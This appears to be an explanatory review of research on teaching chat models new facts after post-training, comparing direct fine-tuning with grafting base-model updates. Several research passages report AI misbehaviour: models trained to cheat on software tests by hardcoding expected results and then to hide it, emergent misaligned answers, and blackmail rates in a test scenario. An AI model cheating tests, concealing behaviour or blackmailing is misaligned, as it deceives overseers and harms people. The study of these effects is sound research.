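# Learning new facts after post-training: chat models compared with their base models

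## How a chat model is made and how new facts are added to its weights

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers build chat models, the assistants that people talk to, in two broad steps. They first train a network on a very large body of text, a step called pretraining, to produce a base model. They then turn the base model into a chat model through post-training, a series of shorter stages. Most of what a chat model knows about the world comes from pretraining, so its knowledge stops at a knowledge cutoff, the date when the pretraining data ends.

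Suppose a company runs a chat model with a cutoff in 2025 and wants it to know the facts of 2026. The company can put documents in the prompt with each question, which works well for many purposes. It can also attempt knowledge injection, which means changing the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) so that they hold new facts. Experiments have given mixed results on the common claim that a chat model takes in new facts less readily than the base model it came from. In some, chat models gain less from the same training, and in others they gain about as much but lose more of their other abilities. Judging the claim requires knowing how hard it is to teach a new fact to any model, including a base model.

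### From base model to chat model

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, explains that pretraining teaches a model only to predict the next token. Training adjusts the model's weights to give a high probability to the token that actually comes next in a document. A base model given a question may well continue with another question, because lists of questions are common on the web.

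In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to imitate the responses. The objective is still next-token prediction, but trainers usually compute the loss only on the response tokens. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026), which describes the training of a research agent, expresses this as a mask that gives tokens in the assistant's replies a weight of 1 and tokens in the instructions or tool output a weight of 0.

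Preference tuning uses comparisons in which people, or a model standing in for them, mark the better of two answers to the same prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a separate reward model to these judgements and then train the chat model towards answers that score well with it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the reward model and trains the chat model on the pairs themselves. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, uses reinforcement learning against a ready-made reward model to improve the quality of open-ended answers, which no program can check, and lowers the score of answers that run too long.

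Developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards when a program can check the answer. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes the Tülu 3 recipe as SFT, then DPO, then this kind of reinforcement learning. The last stage uses mathematics problems and prompts with instructions that a simple rule can check, and the model is rewarded for a correct final answer or for following a constraint.

None of these stages is meant to teach facts. In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) concluded from earlier work that instruction tuning does not necessarily give a model new knowledge, and that preference methods affect the quality and manner of responses more than breadth of knowledge. Reinforcement learning strengthens answers that the model itself produces, so it cannot reward a fact that never appears in them. The knowledge cutoff stays roughly where pretraining left it,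 and adding newer facts to the weights requires separate training.

### Three ways to put a fact into the weights

Take an invented fact: the engineer Ilse Marant designed the Tolvik Bridge, which opened in May 2026. The three usual methods of injection all work by lowering the same quantity, the next-token loss. For a text of $n$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ and a model with weights $\theta$, it is

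$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i \,\log P_\theta(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Here $P_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next, and $m_i$ is 1 for tokens included in the loss and 0 for masked tokens. Suppose the text is "The Tolvik Bridge is the work of Ilse Marant", where the surname is one token. If the model gives "Marant" a probability of 0.001, that token adds about 6.9 to the loss. After training raises the probability to 0.5, it adds about 0.7. Training changes the weights in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the loss.

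Continued pretraining applies this loss to every token of ordinary documents. The owner gathers news reports and encyclopedia pages that mention the bridge and trains the model on them. To limit forgetting (the loss of earlier knowledge or skills), trainers usually take smaller steps than in the original run and often mix in general web text. Only a few of the tokens in such a document concern the bridge's designer, and the rest of the loss comes from the other tokens.

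Question-and-answer fine-tuning makes the fact into a prompt, "Who designed the Tolvik Bridge?", with the answer "Ilse Marant", and masks the prompt so that the model trains only on tokens that bear on the fact. The format also resembles the way users will ask. *Autolearn* (2026) compared this format with raw text on the same documents. On a question about graphene that the model could not answer before, it was correct 54% of the time after question-and-answer training and 28% after training on raw text. On a question about keratin that it already answered well, it was correct 68% of the time after question-and-answer training and 90% after raw text. Each result comes from a single question, so the sizes of the differences mean little, but the format that taught the new fact better also disturbed the old one more.

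Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) trains a model on documents written by a language model. For the bridge, these might include a newspaper report of the opening, a textbook passage on its cables and the script of a television programme about Marant, all written on the assumption that she designed it. Researchers have mostly used SDF to implant false claims for safety experiments, though it can also be used for true ones. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) start with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the fact is true. A model then proposes types of document, generates ideas for specific documents of each type, writes them and revises them after a critique. The researchers put a tag at the start of each document, exclude the tag from the loss, and mix 40,000 synthetic documents with 40,000 ordinary web texts. Without the tag and the web texts,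 the trained model brings up the fact when answering unrelated questions.

Slocum and colleagues apply this method to Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a model that has already been through post-training. They use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that restricts the change in the weights to small low-rank matrices. This often succeeds, but not with every kind of fact. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) uses 10,000 documents per fact in its standard SDF runs and trains on them once.

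### Why new facts are hard for any model

So much text is needed because a model can store a sentence without being able to answer questions from it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six facts such as a birth city, a university and an employer. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on the other half. With one biography per person, the models memorized the text, predicting the first token of each fact with over 99% accuracy, but they answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Most of those correct answers were birth dates, which always came straight after the name. With five biographies per person, in different words and with the sentences shuffled, the models answered 96.6% correctly. They had become better at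 extracting facts in response to questions, not at memorizing them, as some later accounts say, since they had memorized their text in both cases.

Allen-Zhu and Li traced the cause by training simple classifiers to predict facts from the models' internal states. When a model had trained on only one biography per person, the classifiers could hardly predict a person's employer until the word just before it, after the model had processed the birthday, the university and the other facts. The model had tied the employer to the preceding text instead of to the person. When a model had trained on varied and shuffled biographies, the classifiers could predict all six facts as soon as the name appeared. Similarly, a model that has seen one article about the Tolvik Bridge many times may produce "Marant" after the article's exact wording but still fail on the plain question.

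Those were small models trained only on biographies. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) derives the benefit of varied wording mathematically for a one-layer network and reports the same behaviour in modern models. Ovadia and colleagues tested models of ordinary size on 910 multiple-choice questions about American events of late 2023, all after the models' cutoffs. Continued pretraining on the relevant Wikipedia text raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 48.1% to 50.4%, and adding ten paraphrases of each passage raised it to 58.8%. Without continued pretraining, the model reached 87.5% when the passages were retrieved into its prompt. Orca 2, the only instruction-tuned model of the three tested, gained about as much from the paraphrases as Mistral did, though the two differ in more than their post-training.

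Yang, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, used much more varied text. They started with Llama 3 8B Base and 265 articles and short books, totaling 1.3 million tokens. Continued pretraining on the texts themselves slightly lowered the model's accuracy on four-choice questions about them, from 39.49% to 38.15%. They then had GPT-4 list the people, things and ideas in each text and write about how pairs and triplets of them relate. This produced 455 million tokens, about 350 times the original, and training on them raised accuracy to 56.22%. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of the amount of synthetic text, so each further point required multiplying the amount of text. Adding more plain rephrasings of the texts helped much less. Yang and colleagues say that a model generally needs hundreds to thousands of diverse statements of a fact to learn it.

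*Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined what counts as diverse text by training OLMo-2 base models on 36 new scientific papers, court opinions and medical case reports, with the amount of relevant text held equal across conditions. The larger models learned more from versions rewritten as textbook chapters, blog posts and question-and-answer pages than from paraphrases, even on questions about sentences in the originals. The gains were modest. In the run that most closely imitated real pretraining, training on the rewritten versions alone raised the 7B model's score on factual multiple-choice questions from 34.3% to 42.3%. But the model trained this way came last among the trained models on another test, which measured the probability it assigned to exact phrases from the source.

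A model also loses some of what it has just learned. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, resumed pretraining from unfinished checkpoints of OLMo, an open model. Every 100 steps, ten times in all, they inserted passages about invented subjects such as a government of Mars. The probability the model gave to each fact jumped after each exposure, then fell as training continued on other text. Part of each gain remained, and these gains added up. Forgetting slowed over time, with each doubling of the number of steps since the last exposure removing roughly the same share of the gain. Exact copies produced larger jumps than paraphrases, but those gains also tended to fade faster, and the two were about level by the end of the run.

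Chang and colleagues infer that if a fact appears less often than some threshold, the model loses each gain before the next exposure, and further training on the same mixture will not teach it the fact. They also found that a 7B model gained more per exposure than a 1B model, but a checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more than one trained on 170 billion. This suggests that longer pretraining teaches a model more facts but does not help it learn new ones faster.

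Facts also differ in how familiar they are to the model. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, on questions and answers. They first put each question to the model under ten different prompts, sampled many answers, and called the fact unknown if none was right. They then trained the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts, and it fitted the unknown ones much more slowly. When its accuracy on held-out questions peaked, after five to ten epochs (passes through the data), it had fitted most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones.

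After 50 epochs the model had fitted everything, but it had become less accurate on the held-out questions. When it was trained only on unknown facts, its accuracy fell from 37.5% at the early peak to 25.8% at the end. On the held-out questions that the original model had answered most reliably, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learns to give answers that its own knowledge does not support. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) points to a related finding, that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. For example, a model taught that Ilse Marant designed one bridge might start naming her as the designer of others. Gekhman and colleagues studied one model and short factual questions, so the numbers may not carry over. But PaLM 2-S was a base model, so post-training cannot explain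 any of its slowness in learning unknown facts.

The loss on the documents, which is the usual way to monitor continued pretraining, reveals little of this. Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, measured recall, meaning correct answers with no document in the prompt, at every epoch. They collected 9,171 Wikipedia pages about 100 people and places, in newer versions than the models had seen, and trained three instruct models on them with LoRA. The loss fell steadily, but recall did not rise steadily with it. OLMo 7B Instruct reached as much as 49% at the second epoch and then fell. Most of the gains were for people and places that appear often in pretraining data. The models learned little or nothing about rarer ones, which agrees with the slow fitting of unknown facts in PaLM 2-S.

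In a longer run, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct was trained on the 100 main pages for 100 epochs. Recall peaked at 37–38% between the third and fifth epochs, then fell to 20–23% and stayed there, below the roughly 30% it scored before training. The checkpoint with the lowest loss came after this drop, so a developer who chose by loss would have kept a model that had already lost the facts. Accuracy on unrelated multiple-choice questions fell from 50% to under 30% within ten epochs. The untrained model reached about 60% recall when given the right page, so the questions were answerable.

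Mousavi and colleagues trained no base models for comparison, so this result is not evidence against chat models in particular. Their long run also repeated the same pages word for word, a condition in which Chang and colleagues tended to see faster forgetting and Allen-Zhu and Li saw poor extraction. The training text had no chat format, while the test questions came as instructions, so part of the collapse may be a loss of the ability to follow instructions and answer questions, with some of the facts still in the weights. The fall on unrelated questions is consistent with that.

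### Four things that "resisting a fact" can mean

Throughout research on this subject, a claim that a chat model resists new facts can mean that the model learns them more slowly, recalls fewer of them after training, fails to use them, or suffers more damage to its other knowledge or abilities. An experiment can find any one of these effects without the others.

Slower learning shows up in the training curve. The probability of "Marant" rises less with each document, or the model needs more epochs to fit the answer, as PaLM 2-S did with unknown facts. Researchers call a model's general ability to learn from new data its plasticity, and slow learning is one sign that plasticity has declined. A slow model may still reach the same result if training continues.

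Lower final recall means that a model answers fewer questions correctly after training. The result depends on when training stops. With curves like those of Mousavi and colleagues, two models could rank in one order at the fourth epoch and in the opposite order at the tenth.

A model fails to use a fact when the fact is stored in its weights but doesn't show up in its answers. This can happen without chat training, as with the biographies that Allen-Zhu and Li's models memorized but could not extract. Post-training can add another cause, which is refusal to answer. Slocum and colleagues asked their models about claimed events after the knowledge cutoff. The model trained on those claims declined to answer 20% of the time, citing its cutoff, and the untrained chat model declined 50% of the time. Slocum and colleagues excluded these refusals from their scores. If a researcher counted them as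 wrong answers, a chat model that may only have a habit of declining would be scored as lacking the knowledge, and a base model without that habit would appear to have learned more.

Greater damage elsewhere means that the model learns the fact but loses more of its other knowledge and skills. A chat model has more to lose than a base model, since continued training can also weaken its ability to follow instructions. The trainer can partly control this damage. Mousavi and colleagues tried a penalty that kept the model close to its starting point, which protected unrelated skills but prevented almost all learning of the new facts. Two models can therefore reach the same recall with very different amounts of damage, or show equally little damage because one of them has learned nothing. Telling these cases apart requires measuring both recall and damage.

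## What happens when base and chat models are trained on the same material

A clean test of the claim would take a base model and the chat model made from it, train both on the same documents about the Tolvik Bridge, and measure how fast each one learns, how much it recalls afterwards and what it loses. Published experiments each cover part of this. Many teach skills instead of facts. Others add the trained base model's weight update (its weights after training minus its weights before) to the chat model and compare the result with a chat model trained directly, without testing the trained base model itself.

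### Chat models that gained little or got worse

In *Shadow-FT*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned seven Qwen and Llama chat models on 2,000 prompts with highly rated answers. They averaged each model's scores on 19 benchmarks of mathematics, coding, and knowledge and reasoning. The average fell for all three Qwen3 models, for example from 68.0 to 65.7 for the 4B model. It barely changed for three others and rose from 54.8 to 56.0 for Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers also trained the base models on the same examples and added the resulting weight updates to the original chat models. All seven averages were then higher than those of both the original and the directly trained chat models, although the lead over direct training was only 0.2 points for two of them.

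The pattern was less regular across six other models. Direct training lowered Gemma 3 4B's score by almost seven points, but it raised Falcon3 10B's by three points and Yi 6B's by two, slightly more than the route through the base model did.

These benchmarks test general skills that the chat models already had, so a fall in the average reflects damage to other abilities and is weak evidence about how readily the models would learn a new fact. Direct training worked well when Wu and colleagues chose a task that the chat models did badly. After training on 10,000 questions about charts, Gemma 3 12B rose from 37.4 to 53.5 on a chart benchmark, and the 11B version of Llama 3.2 Vision rose from 22.1 to 74.4. The route through the base model gave similar scores, 54.9 and 74.1, but had a clearer lead on Gemma 3 27B, with 63.8 against 60.3 for direct training.

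Wu and colleagues also looked for resistance in the training curves of Qwen3 8B. At the first step, the chat model's loss on the training answers was 22.6% higher than the base model's, and its gradient (a measure of how strongly training pushes the model to change) was 3.25 times as large. After 61 steps, its loss was still 2.4% higher. They attribute this to resistance from the chat model's instruction-following habits. But the chat model's loss started higher and fell by more than the base model's over the same number of steps, so by that measure it did not learn slowly. Post-training gives a model a settled style of answering, and the model may simply assign low probability at first to answers in another style.

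In one experiment, they also tested the trained base model itself. They trained the base and chat versions of Llama 3.2 1B on 1,000 examples of medical reasoning and tested both on five medical benchmarks. The base model's average rose from 29.5 to 30.1, while the chat model's fell from 32.2 to 31.4. The base model's gain of 0.6 points is too small to show that it learns better. Oddly, applying the base model's update to the chat model raised the chat model's average to 34.9, a larger gain than the base model got from the same update.

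Ruan, Du and colleagues likewise find in *GIFT* that fine-tuning a chat model directly often disrupts it. They too train the base model and transfer the update to the chat model, using the chat model's confidence in each token to guide the training. Their aim is also to adapt models to tasks, so their work is more relevant to the damage fine-tuning does to chat models than to how they learn facts.

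Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Construction for Training LLM to Learn Analog Circuit Knowledge*, come closer to teaching knowledge. They used a language model to turn 20 textbooks on electronic circuits into about 15,000 questions with worked answers, mixed these with general reasoning examples, and fine-tuned two 32B models on them. The chat model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, improved from 68.9% to 81.9% on a multiple-choice test about circuits, and reached 84.6% when the researchers penalized it for drifting from the original model's outputs. The score of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model made from the same family through large-scale reinforcement learning, fell from 80.8% to 74.3%, and the penalty hardly helped.

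Chen and colleagues conclude that heavy reinforcement learning uses up a model's plasticity, and they recommend starting from ordinary chat models. They did not train a base model, because they could not have repeated Qwen's post-training afterwards. Their result therefore supports a claim about reasoning models but gives no reason to think that a chat model learns less than its base model. The chat model they trained gained 13 points from plain fine-tuning.

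It is also unclear how much of that gain came from knowledge of circuits. With the penalty in place, training the chat model on the general reasoning examples alone raised its score to 79.9%, a gain of 11 points, compared with 15.7 in the best run. QwQ-32B could already reason well and had less to gain from such examples. Its score may have fallen because training damaged its way of reasoning or because it failed to take in the facts. The test gives only a final score on the subject, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

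### Chat models that did as well or better

Shanghai AI Laboratory wanted to continue training an existing open model on five trillion tokens, about half of them scientific, and had to choose between the base and chat versions as a starting point. *Intern-S1* (2025), the lab's report on the resulting model, describes a trial on a small model. The lab compared the base and chat versions, each with and without continued pretraining, and fine-tuned all four models at the end. The chat version had an advantage only on the coding benchmark.

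The laboratory's explanation is that a chat model keeps its lead when post-training has added a skill, but ends level with the base model when post-training has only brought out what pretraining had already taught. The laboratory also worried that a chat model's narrower range of outputs could hold back later reinforcement learning. On mathematics prompts, the entropy (a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible tokens) was 0.19 for a fine-tuned base model and 0.15 for a chat model after continued pretraining and fine-tuning. The laboratory judged that adjusting the training settings could make up for a difference of this size.

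The trial measured final performance on benchmarks and did not test particular new facts. Every arm also ended with a fresh round of fine-tuning, which could repair damage to chat behaviour before anyone measured it. This may partly explain why *Intern-S1* found no penalty for starting from a chat model, while Wu and colleagues often found one.

Two other comparisons favour chat models. *Training LLMs with Reinforcement Learning for Intent-Aware Personalized Question Answering* (2026) trained base and chat versions from several model families with the same reinforcement learning. The chat models started with higher rewards and converged faster, but the base models nearly caught up by the end. However, the skill being trained was close to what post-training already teaches.

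*Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) covers knowledge editing, which changes single facts by altering selected weights, without a training run on documents. It tracked the general abilities of Llama 2 7B Chat and its base model as the number of edits grew. Most methods affected the two models about equally. Beyond roughly 20 edits, some methods caused clear losses, and the chat model's abilities declined more slowly, most notably under the MEMIT method. The evidence is therefore also mixed on which model suffers more damage.

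The title of an older paper, *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, seems to contradict the claim outright. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 base models on Wikipedia articles about 2023 and tested them, with no article in the prompt, on questions about 256 films. In the usual order, a model trains on the documents first and then on questions and answers about other films. The 7B model then answered 30.3% of the questions correctly and the 70B model 46.4%, even though the models had fitted the documents almost perfectly. When question-and-answer training came before the new documents, the best versions reached 48.1% and 62.7%, gains of 17.8 and 16.3 points. The study is more relevant than most because it measures final recall of new facts.

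But the models that Jiang and colleagues call instruction-tuned are very different from a released chat model. They were trained on short factual questions like those in the test, with no general conversation, preference tuning or training in when to refuse. With training on questions alone, the 7B model scored 28.6%, slightly less than with the usual order, while the 70B model gained about three points. The large gains came when the models also trained on the articles that answered the practice questions, which let them learn how a statement in such an article turns into an answer. The study shows that some kinds of fine-tuning can prepare a model to learn from documents, but not whether full post-training helps or hinders.

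### The same synthetic documents on the base model and the chat model

*Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed paired experiments. The researchers applied SDF directly to chat models. They also applied it to the matching base models, with the same documents and settings, and added the resulting updates to the chat models, which they call grafting. Both procedures produce chat models, so the researchers could run the same tests on the resulting models with the same prompts.

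In the first set of experiments, the documents describe an AI model with one of four unusual behaviours, including a concern for animal welfare and a habit of cheating on software tests by writing the expected results into the code. Such documents mention invented companies, people and products, which Nutter and colleagues call target entities. A model that has learned from the documents should treat these entities as real, but it should not start treating other nonexistent things as real.

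To test this, the researchers gave the models prompts such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" and compared the probabilities of the two possible endings. They did this for the target entities, real things such as penicillin, well-known fictions such as the Millennium Falcon, and names they had made up, such as Tavoxidine, that appeared in none of the documents. They use the term "reality drift" for a shrinking gap between real and made-up entities.

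They also measured how firm the models' preferences were. They asked for choices between pairs drawn from 500 items, fitted a statistical model to the choices, and computed

$$D = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\bigl|\,2P(x \succ y) - 1\,\bigr|$$

where $P(x \succ y)$ is the fitted probability that the model prefers item $x$ to item $y$. The value is 0 if every choice is a coin toss and 1 if every choice is certain. The table gives averages over the four behaviours, with all values multiplied by 100. The behaviour score comes from a language model that judged how clearly the answers displayed the trained behaviour.

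| Model | Version | Belief in target entities | Gap between real and made-up entities | Firmness of preferences | Behaviour score | General capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Untrained chat model | 25.1 | 87.4 | 65.3 | 24.5 | 80.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | Chat model trained directly | 95.1 | 31.4 | 33.4 | 60.9 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | Update from the base model | 98.1 | 69.7 | 44.5 | 53.6 | 77.6 |
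| Llama 3.3 70B | Untrained chat model | 38.5 | 78.0 | 84.8 | 27.2 | 78.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Chat model trained directly | 94.8 | 22.6 | 41.6 | 74.6 | 72.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Update from the base model | 97.8 | 66.1 | 73.3 | 42.5 | 72.8 |

Belief in the target entities ended above 94 in every case. The grafted models scored about three points higher, but the difference was statistically significant only on Llama. With training on this scale (about 40,000 documents for the animal-welfare behaviour), the chat models showed no sign of being unable to learn new material.

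The two methods differed far more in the damage they did. The directly trained Qwen model assigned a 53% probability to Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, being real, compared with 18% for the grafted model and 3% for the original. For Harry Potter the figures were 55%, 25% and 1%. Classifiers applied to the models' internal states also distinguished real from made-up entities less well after direct training than after grafting, so the effect was not limited to how the models completed one kind of sentence. Nutter and colleagues suspect that SDF interferes with the part of post-training that makes a chat model's beliefs and preferences coherent.

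On Llama, grafting raised the behaviour score from 27.2 to only 42.5, compared with 74.6 after direct training. The grafted model treated the target entities as real but showed much less of the behaviour the documents described. A second stage of training, on chat transcripts meant to teach the models to hide the behaviour, shrank this gap from 32.1 points to 2.1. Some of those transcripts contained the behaviour, so the second stage may have taught it again. Afterwards, the grafted models still scored 10 to 35 points lower than the directly trained ones on belief in made-up entities.

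Part of the damage depends on the training recipe. In direct training on Qwen3-14B, adding a masked document tag like the one Slocum and colleagues used lowered belief in made-up entities from 58.8% to 27.7%. With grafting and the tag, belief was 9.7%. The tag also weakened the behaviour, by 12.8 points after direct training and 9.6 points after grafting.

Direct training and grafting gave more similar results on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model with 284 billion parameters that has been through large-scale reinforcement learning. Belief in the target entities rose from 12.6 to 73.3 with direct training and to 75.8 with grafting. The gap between real and made-up entities fell from 83.8 to 77.0 and 79.5 respectively, and the firmness of preferences fell from 67.7 to 56.8 and 63.4. This was one run with one behaviour, and Nutter and colleagues had not tuned the settings for a model of that size.

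#### False facts

A smaller experiment on Qwen3-14B is more useful for the question of learning facts. The researchers trained the model on five false claims, including that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015 and that Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, then asked it 50 questions about each. Before this training, the chat model's answers agreed with the claims 9.8% of the time. Training the chat model directly raised this to 92.8%, compared with 81.8% for grafting.

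The chat model learned the five claims quickly, too. The researchers saved it at every eighth of the training run and tested each saved version on open-ended questions. It first matched the grafted model a quarter of the way through training for two of the claims, and three-eighths of the way through for the other three. Further training added little for most of the claims.

Those early checkpoints also let us compare damage at about the same level of belief, which was 84.2% after partial direct training and 81.8% after grafting. General capability fell from 78.9 in the untrained model to 66.3 with direct training, but only to 78.1 with grafting. Firmness of preferences fell from 65.3 to 33.1 with direct training, but only to 60.1 with grafting. The early checkpoints had missed the last part of the run, where the steps get smaller, and this may have made them look worse. However, grafting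 still did much less damage when the researchers instead matched belief by scaling down the finished update. This is the best evidence that a chat model can learn a fact as well as its base model but suffer more damage in the process.

Some of what the base model learned may be lost in grafting, so the lower belief afterward does not show that it learned less. For example, Nutter and colleagues used chat data to train the base and chat versions of Qwen3-14B on bad medical advice or risky financial advice, which tends to make a model misbehave on unrelated questions too. The directly trained chat models gave misaligned answers to such questions 15% to 17% of the time, and the grafted ones almost never did. Yet on the financial data, the base model's update was slightly larger than the chat model's. Multiplying the base model's updates by 2.5 or 3 raised the grafted models' rate to between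 12% and 16%. This approach did not work for the false facts, because stronger updates quickly broke the model.

#### Comparison with real mid-training

Developers can avoid the problem by adding documents before post-training begins, in a late phase of pretraining called mid-training. Nutter and colleagues did this with Qwen3-14B, training the base model on equal parts of animal-welfare documents and educational web text, and then on 200,000 examples of instructions, science and software work. A control model went through the same steps with web text only. They then trained the control model directly on the animal-welfare documents and also made a grafted version of it.

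Belief in the target entities reached 94 or 95 in the mid-trained, grafted and directly trained models, all of which had learned from the documents. The mid-trained model believed in made-up entities only 5 points more than the control did, while the grafted model gave them a 50% chance of being real and the directly trained model 61%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the control scored 82%, the mid-trained model 92%, the grafted model 65% and the directly trained model 3%. Mid-training did the least damage but also produced the weakest behaviour, scoring 46 against 66 for direct training and 72 for grafting. Grafting is therefore only a rough imitation of mid-training. The post-training here was small compared with a commercial developer's, and longer post-training might have erased more of the new material.

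Results from a 120B Nemotron model suggest that what a base model learns may fade while developers turn it into a chat model. The model's mid-training included documents about good values. Before post-training, it attempted blackmail in 0% of runs of a test scenario, compared with 19% for a control model. After supervised fine-tuning, the rates were 31.5% and 37%. When Nutter and colleagues instead added the mid-training update to the finished control model, the rate was 1.2%. They did not train a chat model of this size directly, so the experiment doesn't compare learning before and after post-training.

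#### Tests across the stages of post-training

The developers of OLMo-3 32B, an open model, released a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. Nutter and colleagues used the animal-welfare documents to train separate updates on the base model and on the checkpoints after SFT, DPO and the final reinforcement learning. They then added each update to the other checkpoints. On the final chat model, the updates learned after SFT or later cut the firmness of preferences from 61.3 to between 31.9 and 44.2, and the gap between real and made-up entities from 72.1 to between 41.8 and 48.7. The update from the base model left both measures nearly unchanged, at 63.4 and 69.5. A second line of OLMo-3 checkpoints, trained to reason at length before answering, showed the same pattern.

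Nutter and colleagues conclude that only an update learned before post-training preserves coherence. But on OLMo-3, the update learned by the base model also taught much less. Grafting it onto the final chat model raised belief in the target entities from 24.4 to 48.3, while direct training raised it to 92.6. When the models answered in their own words, the grafted model never treated the target entities as real, while the directly trained model did so 90% of the time. On the reasoning version, belief reached 73.7 with grafting and 88.6 with direct training. An update that has little effect on belief also has little chance to damage coherence, so the OLMo-3 results are weaker evidence for grafting than the false-fact runs, in which belief was matched. The OLMo-3 results are also hard to reconcile with the idea that post-training makes a model resist new material.

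### Why paired comparisons can mislead

Even after identical training, a base model and a chat model can score differently for reasons unrelated to learning, such as the format of the test. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026), which involved no new training, found that a base model asked to complete text scored 0.116 higher than the chat model of the same family asked through its chat interface. The base model led on every type of fact tested. If someone trained both models and compared only their final scores, this existing gap would look like better learning by the base model. Measuring each model's gain over its own starting score removes part of the problem.

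Training can also change how well a model answers in question-and-answer format. Jiang and colleagues found that their models struggled with this format after several epochs on raw documents, so they mixed in 64 example question-and-answer pairs to prevent this. The same problem may explain part of the collapse that Mousavi and colleagues saw in their long training run.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, matters at least as much. The collapse on GSM8K after direct training came at a rate of $1 \times 10^{-5}$. When Nutter and colleagues lowered it to $2 \times 10^{-6}$, the directly trained model scored 87%, slightly above the control. As they point out, the behaviour also weakened, from 69.1 to 56.7 in the run with the same random seed, but that is still higher than the 46 that real mid-training achieved. The sweep covered only GSM8K and the behaviour score, so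 the model trained at the lower rate may still have confused real and made-up entities. Even so, using a single learning rate for both checkpoints can bias the comparison, because a step size that suits a base model may be too large for a chat model, and the result can look like a permanent difference between them.

The outcome also depends on whether the researchers use LoRA or train all the weights. In the experiments of Wu and colleagues, full training left the coding average of the Qwen3 4B chat model unchanged at 66.4, while LoRA lowered it to 59.6. Most of that drop came from one benchmark, mainly from a part where the score fell from 41.8 to 13.1. Scores on the other two coding benchmarks fell by only about two points. Such an uneven loss may be due more to answers in the wrong format than to lost coding ability. The loss function can matter even more. Chen and colleagues trained a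 7B chat model on their circuit data and got 55.6% with plain SFT and 79.9% with a penalty for drifting from the original outputs. Since changing the loss function can move the same chat model's score by 24 points on the same data, a gap of a few points between a base model and a chat model means little unless the researchers have tuned the training for each.

A larger limitation is that few of these studies tested new facts. Only Jiang and colleagues and Nutter and colleagues trained models on documents and then asked about claims in them that the models could not have learned before. The others mostly measured mathematics, coding, reasoning or the general abilities left after an edit. The same training can affect skills and factual knowledge differently. For example, a chat model may have little left to gain in mathematics because post-training has already covered it, but still know nothing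 about a bridge that opened last month.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of preference tuning. Comparing a released chat model with its base model mixes the effects of all post-training stages. The OLMo-3 runs come closest, since they include checkpoints from before and after DPO. The damage to preferences and to the sense of what is real was already present when the update came from the SFT checkpoint, which suggests that SFT is enough to cause it. But those runs concerned a single behaviour, and the comparison between the SFT and DPO checkpoints covered damage and behaviour but not recall. Testing how preference tuning affects learning new facts would require teaching the same facts to an SFT checkpoint and to the DPO checkpoint made from it, then asking both the same questions.

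## Whether further training makes a model's weights harder to change

A chat model might learn new facts less readily than its base model because of loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes harder to change the longer it trains. A chat model has had more training than its base model, so it should learn more slowly if this explanation is right. Loss of plasticity is different from forgetting, which can also affect a network that still learns readily. Researchers have known of loss of plasticity in small networks for over two decades, but most of the work on language models is recent and concerns pretraining.

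### What could change inside a network

A transformer, the usual design for a language model, alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. A feed-forward layer computes

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = f(xK^{\top})\,V = \sum_i c_i\, v_i$$

where $x$ is the layer's input, $K$ and $V$ are weight matrices, $f$ is a simple nonlinear function, $c_i$ is the activity of unit $i$, and $v_i$ is that unit's row of $V$. The activity $c_i$ sets how much the row contributes to the output, and it also sets how much a training example changes the row. A unit that stays nearly inactive therefore learns almost nothing. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, suggest that as training goes on, a model relies on fewer and fewer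 active units. New facts then have to go into the same rows that hold older ones, so the model both learns less and forgets more.

Attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that determine which earlier words the model draws on, can fail in two ways. A collapsed head puts nearly all its weight on a few positions, while a lazy head spreads its weight almost evenly over the whole text. In both cases, the head may pass on little information specific to the text, leaving fewer useful heads for later training to build on.

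Weights also tend to grow during training. Modern networks rescale the signals inside them, so the effect of a training step depends partly on its size relative to the weight it changes. A step of 0.001 changes a weight of 0.1 by 1%, but a weight of 0.2 by 0.5%. Larger weights may therefore slow learning if the steps stay the same size.

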